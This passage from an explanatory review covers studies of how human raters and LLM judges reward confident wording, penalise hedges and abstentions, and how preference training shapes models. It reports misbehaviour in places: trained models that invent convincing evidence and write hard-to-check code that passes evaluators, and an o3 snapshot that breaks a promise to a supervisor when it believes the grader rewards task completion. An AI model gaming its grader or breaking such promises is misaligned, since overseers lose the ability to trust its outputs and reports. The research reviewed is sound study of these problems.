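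In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against it. A version without its usual safeguards increased belief as effectively as it reduced it. Participants also rated the model more positively when it argued for the conspiracy than when it argued against it. Since the same model wrote both sides, the true side had no clear advantage in fluency. But the arguments differed, and a model arguing for a falsehood can invent striking evidence. The result therefore shows that persuasiveness does not depend on truth, but it cannot separate the effects of wording and content.

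Bad advice can also make people more confident. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of the team shirt in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants who had advice from an AI that was regularly wrong answered correctly a third as often as those without advice and were more than twice as confident, according to PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, a Hungarian press report from July 2026. This comparison does not show how much of their misplaced trust came from the tone of the advice.

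### When assertive wording is right

A model that knows Canberra is the capital of Australia should say so without hedging, and a rater who prefers that answer to a hedged one is showing good judgment. The confidence people express can also indicate how accurate they are. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite a verbal-learning study in which the correlation between confidence and accuracy across each person's own answers averaged 0.48. They doubt that this result applies to eyewitness testimony, where events are more complex and stressful.

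Whether it is a mistake to trust an assertive answer depends on how the model uses assertive wording. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It states 48 of its right answers and 16 of its wrong ones flatly, and hedges the rest. Of the 64 flat answers, 75% are right, compared with 33% of the 36 hedged ones. A rater who knows nothing else about the subject is right to prefer the flat answers.

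Now suppose the model stops hedging and states all 100 answers flatly. Its answers are no more accurate overall, so a flat answer is now right 60% of the time. A rater who still trusts flat answers at the old rate, which was sensible when the model hedged, now overestimates their accuracy by 15 percentage points and can no longer use tone to tell good answers from bad ones.

Finding that people like assertive answers is therefore not enough to show that a judge is biased towards assertive wording. A study needs a right and a wrong answer to the same question, each in an assertive and a cautious version with the same factual claims, length and layout. It also has to report the effect of tone separately for right and wrong answers, because the average effect can be the same for a good judge and a bad one. The scores below, from two invented judges marking out of 10, illustrate this.

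| Answer | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, assertive | 8 | 8 |
| Right, cautious | 7 | 5 |
| Wrong, cautious | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong, assertive | 3 | 7 |

Judge A ranks the answers in the order that Fein and colleagues proposed for a competent reward model, and tone has no effect on its scores on average. Judge B adds three points for assertiveness whether the answer is right or wrong. It gives an assertive wrong answer 7 points and a cautious right one 5. A study that compared only answers of the same tone would miss this problem, because Judge B prefers the right answer by one point when the tone is the same.

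A study also has to hold the judges' knowledge fixed, because someone who knows the answer can score like Judge A, while someone who doesn't has little besides the wording to go on. Even then, a preference for assertive answers in the laboratory may be a reasonable habit from everyday life, where confident people are often better informed. A study could separate habit from bias by telling raters after each answer whether it was correct. Raters who were using tone as evidence should stop rewarding it once they see that it doesn't predict correctness, much as the participants in the witness experiment changed their minds. If they keep rewarding it, they are no longer treating it as evidence of correctness.

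## How judges and users mark hedging and "I don't know"

A judge that prefers assertive answers may be rewarding certainty, penalizing doubt, or both. Researchers can tell which by comparing confident and hedged answers with a plain one. "It's Nouakchott" is plain, "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" adds a strengthener, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" adds a hedge. A judge that rewards certainty scores the strengthened answer above the plain one, and a judge that penalizes doubt scores the hedged answer below the plain one. A model can avoid a penalty for doubt by dropping its hedges, without claiming to be certain.

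### A penalty on doubt without a reward for certainty

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a preference for certainty and a preference against doubt in datasets and models that were public in 2023. They searched four preference datasets, one of them synthetic, that had been used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so the data showed no preference for them. In direct comparisons, plain texts did better than both strengthened and hedged ones, and hedged texts won 8% less often than strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the annotators were biased against doubt but not towards certainty.

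The gaps are small, and the counts do not control for correctness. The team also asked nine language models to express their certainty while answering multiple-choice questions, and 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the strengthened ones. If hedged texts in the preference data were also wrong more often, annotators who cared only about correctness would have rejected them more often.

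The test of the reward model isolates tone better. The team gave the model questions about the capitals of countries, paired with replies using 30 common phrasings. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies means the plain one should win 99.7% of the time. The annotators' preference was far weaker, although they were mostly judging longer and more varied texts.

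A preference for replies that sound certain to people cannot by itself explain these scores. In a trivia game, 25 participants saw only the opening words of an AI agent's replies and chose whether to rely on its answer or look the answer up. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time after either a strengthener or a plain opening, and looked the answer up about 90% of the time after a hedge. Plain statements already sounded sure to these readers, yet the reward model scored plain replies 3.2 points above strengthened ones.

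### Judge models that had the answer key

A grader with a reference answer doesn't need to treat a hedge as evidence, because it can check the answer directly. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested judge models under this condition with the EMBER benchmark. The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions, which people had already marked right or wrong, and had GPT-4o add strengtheners or hedges. Human annotators then checked that the new wording was natural. Five judge models received the question, the reference answer and one version of the answer, and decided whether that version was correct.

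The table shows results for 844 correct answers that GPT-4 wrote. A judge that ignored tone would have the same figure in every column.

| Judge model | Plain answers marked correct | Strengthened | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

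Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the correct answers once they contained a hedge, and GPT-4o rejected about a quarter. Some hedges were strong enough that a strict grader might reasonably decide the writer had not committed to an answer. One began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but". Hedging barely changed the accuracy of the nine human annotators who also marked answers against the reference. Their verdicts were right 87.3% of the time for both plain and strengthened answers, and 87.0% for hedged ones.

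In a second task, the judge models had no reference answer and chose between a right and a wrong response to the same instruction, across 823 pairs. When both responses were plain, Llama-3-8B picked the right one 77.0% of the time. Adding a hedge to only the right response cut this to 46.8%, so the model chose the wrong response more often than the right one. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 93.3% to 88.3%.

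The most striking result comes from a contest between a stronger and a weaker GPT model, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. The stronger model won 58.6% to 41.4% when neither used hedges, but lost 22.8% to 77.2% after the researchers added hedges to its answers. Hedges had barely affected the same judge when it had a reference answer. But in this contest both answers could be right, or both wrong, and the win rates do not show how often the judge chose a wrong answer over a right one. Many of the reversals may have been between answers of similar quality, where a hedge can decide the result without making the verdict less accurate. Even so, a developer who ranked the models this way would have put the weaker one first.

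These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and all except GPT-4 Turbo reacted to hedges more than a grader with the answer key should. The section on correcting judges covers hedging penalties in reward models from 2026.

### Correct answers, hallucinations and abstentions

An answer of "I don't know" gives the user nothing to check or use, so a judge might mark it down even more than a hedge. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, refusals lowered overall scores more than any other fault. The experiment did not show whether people would rather have a false answer than a refusal.

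In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed the same people correct answers, hallucinations and abstentions. Each of 599 adults in the United States read and rated 18 replies that appeared to come from a live AI system, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written them in advance. The questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum, came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each question had a correct answer of two short sentences and a hallucinated version that changed important facts but stayed believable. The abstentions read "I'm unable to answer that question", with small variations.

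The team assigned each participant to one of five conditions. In the first, the system never abstained. In the other four, it abstained on two or four of the 18 questions, with or without giving a reason. The reason was either too little relevant information or conflicting information. In every condition, half of the answers it did give were correct and half were hallucinated. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

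| Condition | Correct answers | Hallucinations | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two, unexplained | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two, explained | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four, unexplained | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four, explained | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason made abstentions noticeably less unwelcome when there were only two among the 18 replies. With four, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. Even with two explained abstentions, average satisfaction across all replies was slightly lower than with no abstentions (3.21 against 3.38).

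If a developer used these ratings as the reward, guessing would always score higher than abstaining. An answer that is certain to be wrong gets about 3.0 points, while an abstention gets 1.2, or 1.9 at best. Any chance of being right widens the gap. A model that abstained only when it would otherwise hallucinate would therefore still get lower ratings.

Participants rated hallucinations about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy and correct answers about 3.9, so on average they noticed a difference. Nahar and colleagues take this to suggest that people may value a definite answer even when they doubt it. But an average near the middle of the scale could combine people who believed the false answer with people who recognised it as false, and those who believed it would have had good reason to be satisfied. Testing whether people prefer an answer they know to be false would require analysing only those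 who recognised it as false.

Participants also did not trust the system more when it abstained. They judged its remaining answers no more accurate or confident than those of the system that never abstained. They were right about the accuracy, because the researchers had spread the abstentions evenly across the questions and half of the remaining answers were false in every condition. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would reward a system whose abstentions did remove errors, especially if they had time to notice.

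The penalty for abstaining depends on what developers ask people to rate. Participants penalized abstentions heavily when they rated single replies, which is the kind of judgment preference training mostly relies on. When they rated the whole system after the last question, on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, their ratings did not differ significantly between the five conditions. The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who preferred the system that never abstained by 0.41 points out of 5. Participants also agreed, with an average of 4.1 out of 5, that it is more ethical for AI to decline than to risk giving false information.

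### How an AI answer displaces a person's own "I don't know"

How people judge an abstention may also depend on whether they think the answer can be found. In the film experiments mentioned in the previous section, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*) gave each participant six questions and let them decline to answer any. The team chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

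In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult the model. When the experiment was repeated with prerecorded AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The effect held in the fifth experiment, where the advice appeared without participants asking for it. Those who were not paid for accuracy declined 35% of the questions without the advice and 1% with it.

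Three of the experiments also tested incentives. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the first of these experiments, the researchers explained the payments only at the start, and participants with AI declined 2% of questions, compared with 1% without payment. In the next two, participants saw a reminder with every question, and the share rose from 2% to 8% in one and from 1% to 7% in the other. This was still far below the 39–41% among paid participants without AI.

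Payment had a clearer effect on accuracy. Among people with access to AI, it raised the share of correct answers in all three experiments, from 7% to 14% in the last one. Paid participants also consulted the model less often when they had the choice. Payment thus made people somewhat more willing to overrule the model's advice, but they still usually gave an answer.

Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, and an AI assistant is often worth following. So when Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the usually wrong advice rules out sensible delegation as an explanation, they are relying on hindsight. With these payments, answering is worthwhile for anyone who is more than 50% sure. Paid participants with AI reported average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, so most of their answers made sense given what they believed, but they trusted the model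 too much. The experiments had no condition with hedged advice, or with advice from a person, so they do not show how much of the effect was due to the model's confident tone.

Nobody in these experiments rated a model's abstention. But a rater comparing two answers usually sees an abstention next to a reply that answers the question. If that reply convinces the rater that the answer is known, "I don't know" will look like a failure, even to someone who would have said the same before reading the reply.

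### When people make good use of a hedge

The trivia game shows that people can learn to use hedges well. Zhou and colleagues had further groups play 50 rounds, this time with Marvin's full answers and with feedback after each round. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer, while looking the answer up scored nothing. In one version, Marvin used strengtheners only when right and hedges only when wrong. Players made the correct choice 97% of the time, on capitals that few of them could have known. (The researchers had excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, which makes the results look better.)

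In a second version, Marvin worded five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds. Players made the correct choice 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% of the time in the later rounds, when Marvin's wording was reliable again. They also became more willing to rely on hedged answers, all of which were wrong. The harm was less lasting when Marvin instead hedged five right answers early on. Players then recovered fully and made the correct choice 98% of the time in the later rounds.

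The wording of a hedge also matters. Kim and colleagues (2024) compared first-person hedges with impersonal ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's reliance on the model when it was wrong more than a phrase such as "there is uncertainty, but" did.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested scores and highlighting instead of hedges. They gave 192 people hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong, and showed the model's uncertainty for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word. None of these displays reliably improved people's accuracy. Marking individual words made people agree with the model more, and marking the steps made them check other sources less. More detail about a model's uncertainty therefore does not necessarily make people more careful.

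The clearest evidence on where hedges should go comes from *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). The study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person who cannot see the board describes a piece, and the AI model GPT-4.1 picks one and places it. In these recordings, the model chose the intended piece only about 36% of the time. The researchers showed the exchanges to 210 people, who decided after each move whether they would accept it. All groups judged the same kinds of moves, but each group saw a different style of message from the model.

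| What the participant saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| Message plus precise description of the piece | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| Description plus hedges on wrong moves only | 36.4% | 73.7% |
| Description plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 50.2% | 60.1% |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 30.1% | 64.8% |

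With the original messages, participants accepted right and wrong moves equally often. The precise description accounts for about half of the fall from 78.3% to 36.4%, because it told participants which piece the model had chosen and they could compare it with the instruction. The hedges account for the other 20.7 points, an effect that only just reached statistical significance (p = .049).

The researchers used the answer key, which no deployed model has, to place those hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the fourth group, they hedged a move when the model's stated beliefs about which piece was meant were spread widely across the possible pieces. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the 13 right moves fell from 87% with the description alone to 49%. People also accepted unhedged wrong moves slightly more often than with the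 description alone, perhaps because they took the missing hedge as a sign of confidence. Overall, these hedges did not help participants tell right moves from wrong ones any better than the description alone had.

### Informative and blanket hedges

A hedge is informative if a model uses it more often on wrong answers than on right ones. A blanket hedge appears equally often on both, as when a model opens every reply with "I may be wrong, but". The two can have identical wording and differ only in how the model uses them across many answers.

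Bayes' rule gives the amount of information in a hedge:

odds that a hedged answer is right = odds that any answer is right × (share of right answers hedged ÷ share of wrong answers hedged)

The model in the previous section answered 100 questions and got 60 right, so the starting odds that an answer was right were 60 to 40, or 1.5. It hedged 12 of its 60 right answers (20%) and 24 of its 40 wrong ones (60%). The odds for a hedged answer are therefore 1.5 × 20/60 = 0.5, so one hedged answer in three is right. If the model hedges everything, both shares are 100%, the odds stay at 1.5, and the reader learns nothing from the hedge.

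By this measure, the hedges based on GPT-4.1's own uncertainty in the puzzle game were close to blanket hedges. About 64% of all moves were wrong, compared with 69% of hedged moves. The hedges still made people reject good moves, which helps explain why they were of so little use.

Marking down a blanket hedge is a bias under the definition given earlier, but it can still be reasonable. Such a hedge takes time to read and may put readers off a right answer, without helping them spot a wrong one. The two invented judges from the previous section show when a penalty for caution is harmful. Judge A responds to caution by taking one point off a right answer and adding one to a wrong answer, while Judge B takes three points off either. The table gives the average scores for the same 100 answers, 60 of them right, under three policies.

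| How the model hedges | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.00 | 7.60 |
| On 12 right and 24 wrong answers | 6.12 | 6.52 |
| On every answer | 5.80 | 4.60 |

Both judges give blanket hedging the lowest score, so that penalty does not distinguish a good judge from a bad one. They differ on informative hedges, which raise the model's average score with Judge A and lower it with Judge B, so Judge B's model does best if it never hedges.

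This changes how to read the contest in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* that the stronger model lost. The researchers had added hedges to its correct and incorrect answers alike, so the judge was marking down hedges that were unrelated to accuracy. That could be defensible for a judge with no other information, though the size of the swing is hard to justify. The same defence doesn't apply to judges that had the reference answer and still rejected correct answers.

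A rater without an answer key cannot score a single reply the way Judge A does. But if comparisons showed which model wrote each answer, the rater could learn from a model's record, as the trivia players did.

Experience with other people is an unreliable guide to what a model's hedges mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that people also hedge to be polite, to defer to someone of higher status or to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong. Listeners can often allow for these motives when they know the speaker. When Ulmer and colleagues compared the hedges and strengtheners of five commercial language models with the correctness of their answers, the results ranged from a perfect match to a negative correlation. A rater who marks down every hedge will therefore tend to favour correct answers from some models and incorrect answers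 from others.

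## What training on such approval does to a model

Raters' preferences for length and confidence are often mild, but training can make a model strongly favour both, because optimisation relies most on the features that raise the reward with the least change to the model.

### Why cheap features change first

Suppose a model answering difficult questions is right 5% of the time and sounds sure 50% of the time, whether or not it is right. The reward is one point for sounding sure plus one point for being right. The table shows the shares given by the formula from the first section, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr). In the last column, the judge often fails to recognise a right answer, so being right adds only a quarter of a point. Given a right and a wrong answer in the same tone, that judge picks the right one 56% of the time.

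| Optimisation strength (β) | Answers that sound sure | Right answers, if worth 1 point | Right answers, if worth 0.25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 73% | 13% | 6% |
| 2 | 88% | 28% | 8% |
| 3 | 95% | 51% | 10% |

At β = 1, training raises the share of answers that sound confident by 23 points and the share that are correct by about 8, although both features earn the same reward. This is because the model already sounds confident half the time but is correct much less often, so training has fewer correct answers to favour. With stronger optimisation, correctness can catch up if the judge can recognise it. If the judge can't, the model ends up sounding confident 95% of the time but is correct only 10% of the time.

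The formula overstates how much training favors correctness, because it assumes that training can find the right answer to every question. In practice, a model that learns an assured tone on one question can use it on all the others, while a fact it learns mostly helps with the question it came from.

The strength of optimisation can also change which behaviours spread. Shapira and colleagues show that under weak optimisation, a behaviour spreads if answers that show it have a higher average reward than answers that don't. Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring answers count most, so a few falsehoods with very high scores can make a behaviour spread even if its average reward is lower. The reward model can also end up favouring correcting the user on average, even if raters prefer agreement on most pairs, when that preference is mild and they firmly reject agreement on the few others.

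### How much of the gain was length

Singhal and colleagues measured how a model changes when it is trained against a reward model that tends to score longer answers higher. They took versions of Llama-7B that had been trained only by imitation and trained them with reinforcement learning on each of three datasets. The answers grew longer on all three.

To isolate the effect of length, the team sorted answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Any gain within a bin must come from something other than length. They then repeated the training with a reward that measured only how close an answer came to a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Language models acting as judges compared the resulting answers with the starting model's.

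| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

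On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer answers. The estimate that only 2% of the gain was not due to length is uncertain, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. That share was 15% with a stronger penalty on drift from the original model, which kept the lengths closer together. Stack Exchange answers were already near the length limit, so there was less room to raise the reward by extending them.

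The length-only reward contained no information about correctness, helpfulness or even the question, yet it reproduced nearly all of the improvement in win rate. The judges' preference for longer answers cannot fully explain this. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the model before this training averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while answers from the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty on drift ruled out repetitive padding and so pushed the model towards more descriptive text. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

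The model therefore seems to have learned to add detail, which may well have made its answers more useful. But nobody checked whether the detail was true, and neither the length reward nor the win rate would have revealed errors.

### More convincing without being more correct

Measuring how this training affects correctness requires an answer key that the training does not use. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks that have one. In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In APPS, a programming test, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

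The team trained one QuALITY model with a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots' replies. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest official tests, to imitate evaluators in a pilot study who had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

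People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For QuALITY, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run tests. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| | QuALITY, reward from verdicts on arguments | QuALITY, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
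| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators accepted far more of these wrong outputs after training, even though they spent as long on the QuALITY questions as before and slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

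The evaluators' comments suggest why. The trained QuALITY models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that had fewer helper functions and were harder to read. One of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the official ones.

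In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind the QuALITY results. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The model being trained received a passage cut so short that GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the Chatbot Arena setting, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

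They then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with a change from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. When they used the new model but kept the passages cut, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the limited information as part of a realistic test of human evaluation, but the original paper does not mention it.

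The QuALITY experiments are therefore poor evidence about ordinary preference training. They do show what can happen when the model usually cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot recognise it, so that the model can improve almost nothing except its persuasiveness. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strongly Wen and colleagues' experiments show it. They reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut off, but did not test how much this affected the result.

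### Stated confidence

The evaluators in those experiments judged whole arguments, not confidence alone. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated confidence by adding a score, such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2", to otherwise identical answers. They took the answers from RewardBench, a test set of pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and told the reward model what the scale meant.

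The reward models consistently gave the version with the high number a better score, both when the answer was the better one in its pair, which is reasonable, and when it was the worse one. When the better answer had a low number and the worse answer a high one, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they had without numbers. The numbers were random, so they contained no information about quality.

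This looks like a reward for confidence, but it could also be a penalty for doubt, because Leng and colleagues compared identical answers with high and low confidence numbers and did not test a version with no number. Zhou and colleagues did include plain replies, and their reward model scored "I am certain" below a plain statement. In either case, a model that has to state a number earns a higher reward by stating a high one.

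Models that had undergone preference training stated high confidence. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, two models trained only by imitation spread their confidence over much of a 0–10 scale. Their counterparts after preference training, one with reinforcement learning and one with DPO, mostly gave numbers near the top. In the team's own training runs on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, standard reinforcement learning generally raised accuracy but worsened calibration, so the models' stated confidence was a poorer guide to whether their answers were right.

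Other evidence is mixed. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that overconfidence rose during preference training in all four training recipes it examined, while accuracy barely changed. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a recent reward model and found that neither its stated confidence nor its accuracy changed unless they also penalised length. That model had already been trained as an assistant, which may have raised its confidence beforehand. Still, the result is evidence that preference training does not automatically cause overconfidence.

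### Models that act on what they believe the grader wants

A model can acquire a confident style without representing anything about who is judging it. It could also form beliefs about its grader and act on them. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They used four snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

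A model that serves its users behaves the same as one that serves its grader as long as users and grader have the same preferences. To tell the two apart, the team made two copies of each snapshot and trained them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one way of writing Python loops and users preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the two copies then write different code, each following the grader's supposed preference, the model gives more weight to the grader than to the user.

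On average across 14 coding tests, later snapshots followed the grader more strongly than earlier ones did, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, later snapshots differed comparatively little from earlier ones. This makes it less likely that later snapshots had simply become better at absorbing whatever was in the documents.

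The team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
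|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. It was the most dishonest model in the table under one belief and the most honest under the other. A model like this could be very truthful if it believed its grader rewarded truth and could tell truth from falsehood. It might stop being truthful if it believed otherwise, and its record under a good grader would not reveal that risk.

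The experiment is weaker evidence about whether models state facts truthfully. Neither way of writing a loop is the correct one, and breaking a promise is a different kind of dishonesty from giving a false date. The grader in the documents also scored code automatically, whereas indifference to facts would matter most with human raters who lack an answer key. Højmark and colleagues stress that the trend comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks.

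### Do such a model's assertions track truth?

Some philosophers conclude that training on approval makes a model produce assertions without regard to whether they are true. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) bases this conclusion on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter cares only about the impression a statement makes.

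1. Training makes a model more likely to give answers that earn a high reward.
2. The reward comes from raters' approval and contains no separate measure of truth.
3. Raters approve of fluent, confident and comprehensive answers, and mark down refusals and admissions of doubt.
4. Training therefore selects assertions for the impression they make, and truth "carries no gradient": becoming more truthful does not raise the reward.
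5. To produce assertions for the impression they make, without regard to whether they are true, is to produce bullshit.
6. The model's assertions are therefore bullshit, and they track approval and not truth.

DeVilling applies Frankfurt's account to the process that produces the assertions, so the argument does not require the model to have beliefs or intentions. DeVilling argues that facts are optional in this process, and that it has an air of authority without the evidence to support it. The paper is conceptual and includes no tests of these claims.

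Raters favour assertive answers and miss many errors, but in Hosking and colleagues' experiment factual errors still lowered ratings. Accuracy was therefore rewarded to some extent even without a separate measure of it, which weakens the claim that training on approval gives a model no incentive to be accurate.

Suppose two identical models receive the same training on the same questions, except that one model's raters have an answer key (the keyed model) and the other's do not (the unkeyed model).

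Suppose one model is trained on approval from raters who have an answer key, and another on approval from raters who don't. Both models learn to say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, because both groups of raters know it. But if the question is the date of an obscure treaty, which the raters don't know, the first model earns approval only for the right date, while the second earns the same approval for any date given in the same tone. Approval then gives the second model no incentive to be accurate. If it learned the right date in pretraining, however, it may well keep giving it, because nothing in the approval favours another date.

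Training affects the two models differently on the remaining questions. If the unkeyed model's raters share a popular misconception, they will prefer the answer that repeats it, and training will push the model away from a correct answer it has already learned. If neither model has learned the answer, the unkeyed model gets the most approval for confidently making one up. The keyed model gets no credit for a made-up answer that is wrong, but training may still favor guessing if its raters also give no credit for "I don't know".

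If the key has a misprint, the keyed model will learn the wrong date as readily as the right ones. In that sense its assertions track approval too, and the only difference is that its raters' approval depends on the truth more often. If DeVilling's argument rests only on the fact that training rewards approval, it proves too much, because it applies equally to a model trained on a nearly perfect key. The relevant factor is how closely approval follows truth on the question at hand.

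Wen and colleagues ran something close to this experiment by also training their models directly on the answer key and having evaluators judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had after training on the imperfect rewards. On QuALITY, the reward did nothing to improve the arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The model trained on the key was more often right but less persuasive, which supports the idea that the judge's knowledge, and not reinforcement learning as such, determines what the model learns.

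A defender of preference training can reply that most of the questions people rate are checkable. Someone who asks for a recipe, a summary or a working formula often knows enough to notice a bad answer. A false answer has to be consistent with everything else the rater knows, and a true one usually is already, so telling the truth is often the easiest way to earn approval. The rise from 49% to 72% in Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment is consistent with this argument. Their reward model had learned from ordinary users' preferences and had no answer key, but the trained model became more accurate once both models could read the passage.

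The reply is convincing for questions that raters check, but they leave many checkable questions unchecked. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers found, even when instructed to look facts up. Training on checkable questions can also teach a model to be truthful only where a rater is likely to notice a false answer. Højmark and colleagues found this kind of conditional honesty in the late o3 snapshot.

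The reply also doesn't cover how sure an answer sounds. DeVilling describes a model that is 70% confident of each of 50 answers, gets 35 of them right, and states all 50 without hedging. A rater who checks every answer will find the 15 errors but won't see that the model was only 70% confident of them. If the rater approves more strongly of the 35 correct answers because they sound certain, training can make the model more accurate and still teach it to leave out its uncertainty. Leng and colleagues' training runs, in which accuracy generally rose while calibration got worse, fit this pattern.

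## Correcting judges for length, style and tone

Developers can correct for a judge's preferences by adjusting a ranking after the judging is done, or by changing a reward model before they train an assistant on it. Changing the reward model is riskier, because the assistant will learn from any mistake in the correction, whereas a mistake in adjusting a ranking puts some models in the wrong place.

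### Win rates at equal length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that length could easily change the result. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

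Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. It starts by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

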